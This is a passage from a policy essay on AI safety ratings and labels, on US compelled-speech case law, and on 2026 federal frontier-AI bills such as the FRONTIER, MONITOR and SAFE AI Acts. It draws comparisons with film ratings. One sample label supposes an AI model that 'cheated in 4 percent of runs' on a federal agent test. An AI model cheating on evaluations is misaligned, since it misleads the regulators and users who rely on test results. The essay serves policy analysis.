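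X Corp. v. Bonta (2024) is closer to AI. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The federal appeals court for the western states found that these reports would make companies express opinions on disputed political questions and were not commercial speech, since they did not offer anything for sale. The court therefore applied a much stricter test, which it thought the requirement would probably fail. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce that part of the law. A few weeks before X Corp., in NetChoice v. Bonta, the same court had ruled against requiring online businesses to report on the risk of children seeing harmful material on their services.

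Illinois required shops to put a graded sticker, a large "18", on video games that met the state's definition of sexually explicit. In Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich (2006), a federal appeals court held that the sticker conveyed a subjective and highly controversial message, unlike a plain statement of what a product contains.

These cases suggest that the wording of an AI label would matter a great deal:

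- "Cheated in 4 percent of runs on the federal agent test, November 2026" reports a measurement, and a court would probably treat it as factual if the test was sound.
- "Not approved for weapons-related biology" is also factual if an approval scheme exists.
- "Unacceptable risk for teenagers" is a verdict. A developer forced to print it could argue, with some justice, that the state was making it repeat an opinion it rejects.

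A letter grade is partly a measurement and partly a judgment. Carmakers already have to print the government's crash-test stars on new cars' window stickers, and those stars also reduce several measurements to a simple scale. But crash tests are far more settled than AI tests. If a developer could show that a reasonable change in method would raise its grade from a C to a B, a court might doubt that the grade was uncontroversial.

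A government can avoid most of this by publishing the grade itself. Compelled-speech rules protect a company from having to deliver the message, but they don't stop an agency from posting its own findings online, where newspapers and app stores could repeat them. Fewer parents would see the grade there than on the product.

### What Congress is considering

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills on the most advanced AI that were under consideration in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None has become law. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October and The Next Web summarised in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

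| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Could the government block a model? | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised November 2026) | Independent verifiers | Yes | Leaves stronger ones in place |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Yes, and every advanced model would need approval before release | Leaves stronger ones in place |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Yes, if it seemed unacceptably dangerous | Leaves stronger ones in place |
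| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some; Anthropic promised to reword this |

The SAFE draft goes furthest of the three bills. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would create a risk for insurers to cover. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer.

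The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish the most familiar kinds of document. The July version required large developers to publish their safety policies and a redacted report of a yearly audit. Every developer of a model above a certain size also had to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, much as California's SB 53 requires. The very largest developers had to hire a licensed verifier with access to confidential records. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it had 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order lasted 90 days, and each renewal needed a new finding. The developer could challenge the final order in court.

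That procedure avoids the mistake Kenosha made, because the private verifier only reports a concern and an official who answers to the courts makes the decision. But the procedure depends on a capable office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical commentary on the July version, predicted that the office would be "unprepared" and "underpowered". It also noted that the office could raise the size threshold for coverage but not lower it, which would matter if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

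These bills would produce audits, reports and decisions about release, but apparently no simple grade for the public. A separate bill on chatbots for children is closer to a rating. According to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), providers would undergo an independent child safety audit every year, and the public would get a summary. If the summaries had a common format, a charity could turn them into grades.

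### Is the threat of law strong enough?

In 1968 the MPAA feared a patchwork of local age laws, and the Supreme Court had just told cities how to write them. AI companies face a similar threat from the states and a less certain one from Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to the headline of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it still in committee. Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes a strong law more likely, but President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

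The executive branch has already acted without Congress. Its June order cut a proposed period of early access to new models from 90 days to 30 and rejected compulsory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Yet that same month the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. By December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing. Other companies saw Anthropic lose its main product for 19 days, which gives them reason to take the threat seriously even without a new statute.

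Federal law could also remove the threat by overriding state rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft from the same sponsors the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so many state AI laws. If Congress had replaced local film rules with a weak national one in 1968, the studios would have had much less reason to police themselves.

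The threat of legislation led the six companies to promise the White House that they would use auditors, internal safety teams and board reviews. These resemble what the bills would require, but the companies did not promise public grades. Companies that regulate themselves to avoid a law tend to copy the law they fear, and nobody in Washington is seriously threatening AI companies with a rating system. The children's chatbot bill is the closest to an exception.

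Critics can also argue against welcoming self-regulation at all. The film industry adopted ratings largely to keep governments out, and it succeeded, but on this view keeping governments out of AI would be a bad outcome. A voluntary audit gives legislators a reason to wait, and after Brown it might also give a company's lawyers an argument against some laws once they pass. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accepts voluntary verification for everyday risks, such as unreliable office software, but calls catastrophic risks "too consequential to leave optional".

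The history of film gives this view some support. Cinemas were still enforcing the R rating poorly in 2000, more than three decades after the system began, and Congress never passed a law to make them do better. That delay was tolerable because the worst result was a 14-year-old seeing a violent film, but a similar delay with AI could do more harm. Still, voluntary testing can prepare for a law by training evaluators and showing which tests work, and Congress has few people who could write those tests from scratch. The White House accord will be easier to judge once the first audits are due, but they don't have a due date yet.
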